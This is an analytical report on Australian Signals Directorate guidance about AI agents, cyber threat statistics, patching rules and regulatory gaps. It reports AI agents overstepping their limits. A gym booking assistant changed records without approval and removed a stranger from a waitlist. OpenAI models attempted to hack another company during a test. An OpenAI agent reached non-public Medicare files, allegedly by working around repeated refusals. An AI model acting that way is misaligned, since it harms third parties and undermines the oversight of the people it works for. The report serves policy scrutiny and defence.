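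ASD stressed that OpenAI had intentionally left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. This helps explain why the models could attempt the hacking, but it is less reassuring about their conduct, because attacking another company was not part of the test. In response, ASD mostly repeated the May advice. It also asked organisations to support their agents with "strong model alignment", which is hard for customers to follow because the developer does most of the work that shapes a model's behaviour.

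The second incident was much smaller. ABC News reported on 10 August that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved removing anyone. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the incident as an example of the goal misalignment described in the May guidance, including specification gaming. This gave ASD a real example in addition to its hypothetical one about uptime, although its note relies on the ABC's report.

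ASD used the gym incident to extend the low-risk rule to individuals. It told them to keep a person involved in reviewing and approving what an agent does, particularly when the agent deals with outside services or other users. It also warned organisations that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in their online services quickly and at scale.

In September, after the government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, ASD issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. According to White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* (2026), ASD warned that AI agents could take unprompted actions. It urged organisations to use authentication safeguards, keep systems updated and strengthen their incident response plans.

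The May guidance is mainly for organisations that build or run agents, while the August and September statements address the risk from other people's agents. Neither the gym's other customers nor the agency behind the Medicare portal had chosen to use the agent that affected them. Limits on an organisation's own agents don't stop agents from outside, so it has to rely on ordinary defences against those, such as authentication and installing updates promptly.

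In September, *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announced advice on how an agent's harness, broadly the software around its model, affects security, governance and operational risk. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* followed in November, with advice on governance, monitoring, incident response and human oversight for organisations that test the cyber capabilities of models and agents.

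### Can agents stay on low-risk tasks?

The agencies open *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* by observing that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical work. Later in the introduction, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Most of their own scenarios break this rule, since the agents in them approve payments, retrieve customers' account information or patch company devices. The agencies also recommend requiring both agreement between several agents and human approval for "high stakes actions", although an organisation that strictly followed the rule would not let its agents take such actions. They seem to have expected that many organisations would not follow it.

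ASD also has its own reason to want agents in important roles. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published less than four weeks after the agent guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) argued that attackers are using AI to work faster and at greater scale, straining defences that depend on manual work. In its July note, ASD judged that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". Abigail Bradshaw, ASD's Director-General, urged organisations in September to embrace AI as a defensive tool, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026).

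Hugging Face's experience gives this view some support. White reported that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the company had used AI to defend itself during the July attack. Safeguards on the leading models initially prevented Hugging Face from using them for defence, so it turned to open-source tools. Delangue has a commercial interest in promoting such tools because his company runs a platform for sharing them, but the case does show a defender benefiting from AI during an attack.

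However, defensive work is often not low-risk. An agent that only reads and ranks alerts needs only limited access, but one that installs patches or disconnects infected computers needs control over important systems. A mistake or a successful prompt injection could then shut down the services it protects. Requiring human approval for each action reduces that danger but loses some of the speed that makes the agent useful.

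ASD treats low-risk work as a starting point. In July it advised organisations to begin with "clearly defined, lower-risk use cases" and to expand an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope later, as confidence and assurance measures mature. The conclusion of the May guidance also advises "beginning with" low-risk tasks, although its introduction permits only those. For defenders, the August note describes AI that supports analysis, prioritisation and decision-making, which leaves room for people to make the final decision. In its guidance on cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also calls human oversight essential and warns that excessive access or automated actions without safeguards can open new paths for attackers.

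This is a reasonable order in which to adopt agents, but the gym incident shows that an agent can do harm even when its task is not sensitive. The agent was asked to book an exercise class, yet it changed another company's records, and a stranger lost a place on a waiting list. The risk depends at least as much on what an agent can change as on what its user asks for, and ASD comes close to recognising this in its August advice on outside services and other users.

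ASD has also not explained how an organisation would know that it is ready to give an agent more autonomy. The May guidance calls for continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's role, but it sets no threshold, and the agencies consider the available evaluation methods immature. Critical infrastructure operators that already rely on agents have a harder problem, because they can no longer start small. The agencies' advice to roll back autonomy and access applies mainly after a failure, by which time a power station or hospital may already have been harmed.

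## Threat assessments, Australian rules and how the advice has held up

In its advice on AI, ASD assumes that attackers gain enough from AI to justify extra work by defenders. It argues this each year in its Annual Cyber Threat Report, which covers the twelve months to June.

### What ASD counts and what it judges

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2022–23* (2023) treated AI as a side issue. Richard Marles, the defence minister, mentioned its "added complexity" in the foreword, and ASD listed it alongside complicated supply chains as a security challenge.

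A year later, the Australian Signals Directorate judged in its *2023–24 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2024) that AI lets criminals operate with less skill. It gave little evidence for this. It described an imaginary criminal, Eve, who uses AI to research a victim and write her a convincing email, and it cited press reports of an employee who transferred millions of dollars after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake.

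The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–2025* (2025) was firmer, stating that AI "almost certainly" helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and that criminals were using it to search stolen data for passwords and blackmail material. For 2025–26, Marles called AI "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape", according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). The Directorate's own *ASD releases seventh annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* was a little more restrained, saying that AI is making attacks, scams and phishing more efficient and convincing.

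| Year | Judgement about AI | Incidents ASD responded to | Cybercrime reports | Warnings to organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | One of several challenges | Over 1,100 | Nearly 94,000 | No comparable total |
| 2023–24 | Lowers the skill criminals need | Over 1,100 | Over 87,400 | More than 930 |
| 2024–25 | "Almost certainly" adds speed and scale | 1,253 | Over 84,700 | More than 1,700 |
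| 2025–26 | Adds scale, speed and sophistication | 1,524 | Over 82,000 | More than 4,400 |

The judgements in the threat assessments have changed far more than the counts of incidents and cybercrime reports, which do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. Incidents rose by 22% in the latest year, but ASD thinks better awareness and reporting are a likely reason for the increase in attacks it saw. Cybercrime reports have fallen every year, although ASD believes most cybercrime goes unreported.

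Extensive compromises rose from 26 to 40, but incidents aimed at national security bodies or systems of national significance fell from 50 to 23, and none of the year's incidents cut off an essential system. Medium-sized businesses reported an average loss of $141,300, up 45%, according to The Queenslander's *‘Take action’: alert as cyber outages set to intensify* (2026). ASD linked these losses to a lack of senior IT staff.

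The warning totals are also hard to compare across reports. ASD described the 4,400 warnings as an increase of almost 80%, but that figure is about 160% higher than the 1,700 in its previous report. The new total adds individual notifications to collective ones, so ASD may have changed how it counts.

ASD's most striking statement about speed has a similar weakness. In the 2025–26 report, it wrote that defenders once had "months to patch" (install updates that fix software flaws) and now have days or even hours. Alexander Martin pointed out that ASD gave no data linking AI to faster exploitation, and that ASD accepted AI had "not introduced new cyber threats".

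For its 2022–23 report, ASD studied 60 flaws from July 2020 to February 2023, a period mostly before the release of ChatGPT. Attackers exploited one in five of them within 48 hours of a patch or other advice becoming available, and half within two weeks. AI may well have shortened the time since then, but many defenders already had only days or weeks to respond.

ASD used some AI tools to compile the latest report, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Readers would benefit from knowing what the tools did, because using AI to polish a paragraph carries little risk, but using it to sort incidents into categories could introduce errors into the national figures.

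### Two notices in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an advanced ability to find and exploit software flaws. Two days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice on what such models would mean for Australian organisations. Finding a serious flaw used to take rare expertise and a lot of time, so many flaws stayed hidden for years. ASD expected each new generation of models to make the search cheaper and easier. It also saw an advantage for defenders, because developers who use the models to find existing flaws first can remove them.

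The notice relied mainly on Anthropic's own account of its model, Mythos. Three weeks later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued an update with outside evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found that Mythos could join separate hacking tasks into a complete intrusion. On some runs it finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that a single release fixed 271 flaws the model had identified.

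Researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws, so ASD now considered it unsafe to assume that attackers would be many months behind the best AI. It also wrote that getting the basics right would no longer be enough. ASD had recommended AI mainly to organisations that write software in its first notice, but in the second it told organisations in general to consider how AI could help protect their systems. It expanded on this advice in its May guidance on cyber defence and its July note on agents.

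ASD was less careful in concluding from the British tests that existing defences, properly implemented, still slow down AI-enabled attacks. The tests support this for segmentation, which means dividing a network into separate parts, because the model often failed where the testers had added segmentation. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and no alerts, so the tests could not show whether a security team would have caught the model. Later models have also surpassed the one ASD described.

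The practical advice has three main parts:

- **Patch every day.** Organisations should consider installing all patches, including those for minor flaws, because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.
- **Expose fewer systems.** They should check which systems outsiders can reach, ask whether each connection is necessary, and isolate what remains.
- **Use AI for defence.** They should look for their own flaws before an attacker does.

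Daily patching is a large change from 2022–23, when ASD asked for patches within 48 hours if a flaw was critical or attackers had a working exploit, and within two weeks otherwise. ASD also accepted then that some organisations could not patch at once because their services had to stay available. In October 2026, its Director-General, Abigail Bradshaw, reversed that priority, with The Queenslander quoting her as saying that "system security must be prioritised over system availability". She also warned Australians to expect frequent outages.

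Days before her warning, governments and companies were rushing to fix flaws that a powerful OpenAI model had found in a programming language behind much of the web.

Faster patching carries risks that ASD only partly addresses. ASD tells organisations to reconsider how long they test patches before installing them, but testing catches updates that break something and gives organisations time to hear about any that an attacker has tampered with. ASD suggests buying from reputable suppliers and using cloud services that handle the patching, which would help a small firm more than a power company with old equipment.

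### How advice becomes a duty

The April notices bind nobody. ASD's advice gains legal force when other bodies build it into their own rules.

ASD writes the two documents that matter most for this. The Information Security Manual (ISM) is a catalogue of security controls, aimed mainly at specialists. The Essential Eight is a short list of priorities:

- patch applications
- patch operating systems
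- use multi-factor authentication
- restrict administrator privileges
- allow only approved programs to run
- restrict Microsoft Office macros, small programs inside documents
- switch off risky features in everyday software
- keep regular backups

Organisations measure their progress on the Essential Eight against a scale of maturity levels.

The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), issued by the Department of Home Affairs, makes some of this mandatory for federal government bodies. Since 2022 it has required them to reach the second of the scale's three levels. The department can also give binding directions. In February 2025 it ordered federal bodies to remove products of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from their systems, a far blunter measure than anything in ASD's guidance on AI.

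Many operators of critical infrastructure must follow a recognised security framework, and one option is the Essential Eight at its lowest level. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority requires banks and insurers to match their security to the threats they face. All company directors owe their company a duty of care and diligence. ASD's advice does not define that duty, but a director who had ignored a public warning would find it harder to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

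Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mainly on existing laws instead of a general AI statute. ASD's advice therefore reaches most businesses indirectly, through rules on security, privacy and corporate conduct that lawmakers did not write with AI agents in mind.

The Essential Eight has the same limitation. Restricting administrator privileges would reduce the damage from a hijacked agent, but nothing on the list would prevent a prompt injection. The ISM is better suited to AI controls because it is longer and ASD has updated it every quarter, but a business that adopts only the Essential Eight would not see those controls.

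### The Medicare statistics portal

An incident in June 2026 tested these arrangements. An OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare reached files on a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. The government disclosed the incident in late September.

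OpenAI and the government disagree about the extent of the access. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese alleged that the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining. Both said there was no evidence that it had reached personal Medicare or patient records.

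Outsiders also questioned whether the incident was a hack. Albanese had said the agent found a way around repeated refusals. But Alexander Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived versions of the site suggested a misconfiguration, in which case the agent might not have needed a workaround. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the British NCSC, said it was unclear whether the incident was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, which could help settle the question.

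If the website was misconfigured, a government body already subject to the PSPF missed a basic fault, and ASD's April advice to check which systems outsiders can reach was right. If the agent did get around a block, it overstepped while doing a harmless task, much as the gym booking assistant did.

The delay in reporting exposed a clearer gap in the rules. OpenAI told the government 84 days after the event, and existing rules do not seem to have required it to report sooner. Australia's data breach scheme applies when a breach involves personal information and is likely to cause serious harm. A separate scheme, in force since May 2025, covers ransomware. Neither scheme appears to cover an agent that enters a government system without taking personal data.

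Both OpenAI and the Australian government contributed to the delay. Emails and texts showed "delays and worries in Canberra", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ASD's most visible contribution was the September alert on misaligned AI, which gave organisations advice on protecting themselves but could not compel OpenAI to act. ASD left the incident out of its latest threat report, although it happened within the year the report covers. In the foreword, Marles referred only to new threats from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing".

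The government responded with a task force, a parliamentary inquiry and a possible referral to the Australian Federal Police. The Straits Times described OpenAI as contrite before an Australian inquiry, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. A duty to report such incidents promptly would fill the gap more directly than more advice to website owners.

### Do organisations follow the advice?

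ASD's surveys for 2023 and 2024 found that most federal bodies fell short of the Essential Eight level that the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) requires.

ASD's case studies suggest that old, well-known failures still cause much of the damage. The most severe incident it handled in 2023–24 began with a known flaw in an unpatched test server. In another case, the security company Fortinet issued a patch in May 2019, and ASD repeated the warning in April 2021. An Australian organisation that had still not installed the patch reported a successful attack that September. The Shire of Serpentine Jarrahdale, a rural council near Perth, suffered an intrusion in 2023 after missing one update, although its IT manager said it was "quite diligent" about patching. If organisations struggled to meet a two-week deadline, many will probably fail to patch every day.

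The evidence is better for ASD's direct warnings than for its AI guidance. In May 2026 it alerted 340 organisations to flaws in cPanel, a program for managing websites, which brought more than 60 incidents to light. But as Martin noted, ASD does not disclose how many recipients act on its warnings or how many attacks the warnings prevent. No comparable figures show whether organisations that follow the AI guidance suffer fewer incidents than those that ignore it. ASD says that basic measures can prevent most of the incidents reported to it, which is plausible, but ASD also wrote the advice.

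### The case for cooperation, and the objections

The Five Eyes partnership gives ASD knowledge that it would struggle to produce alone. Britain's tests of Mythos let ASD check a company's claims within three weeks. According to The Queenslander, Australian authorities and their partners now continually test new models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. Australia contributes as well. In July 2024 ASD and its partners published an advisory that used evidence from attacks on Australian networks. It covered APT40, a hacking group that they link to China's Ministry of State Security. Joint publications also influence software companies more than a country of Australia's size could by itself.

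Martin's complaint about missing data is the most specific criticism from a named author. Other objections follow from how ASD and its partnerships work.

ASD cannot enforce its advice. It stresses that it "is not a regulator" and does not share what victims tell it without their consent. A company is more likely to report an attack to an agency that cannot fine it. In August 2025, reports from several victims of the Akira ransomware group helped ASD identify about 40 potentially vulnerable Australian organisations. ASD published an alert, and the attacks declined. Enforcement is left to other bodies, but the Medicare case shows that they may have no suitable rule to enforce.

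ASD's April notices are good evidence that official guidance can keep up with AI. The first took two days, and ASD corrected it with a second within the month. Joint guidance is more likely to fall behind because several governments have to agree on it, and so are the binding rules that depend on ASD's documents. An organisation that meets its legal minimum could be well behind ASD's latest advice.

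The objection that ASD depends on American companies is harder to answer. Anthropic supplied most of the information behind the first April notice, and OpenAI decided when Australia learned about the Medicare incident. ASD wants a closer relationship with the companies that build the most capable models, which would bring more information and earlier warnings but might make it more reluctant to criticise them. British testing offers some independence, although the testers also depend on access to the models. Relying on American agencies carries a similar risk, because they led several of the main AI publications and Australia has no control over their budgets or priorities.

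ASD's offensive work gives it a reason to keep some software flaws secret. Under its published principles, ASD discloses flaws by default but may withhold one that has intelligence value. AI weakens the argument for secrecy because, if cheap models can find flaws that experts missed for decades, others are more likely to discover a flaw that ASD keeps for its own operations. Australian organisations remain exposed to that flaw while ASD withholds it.
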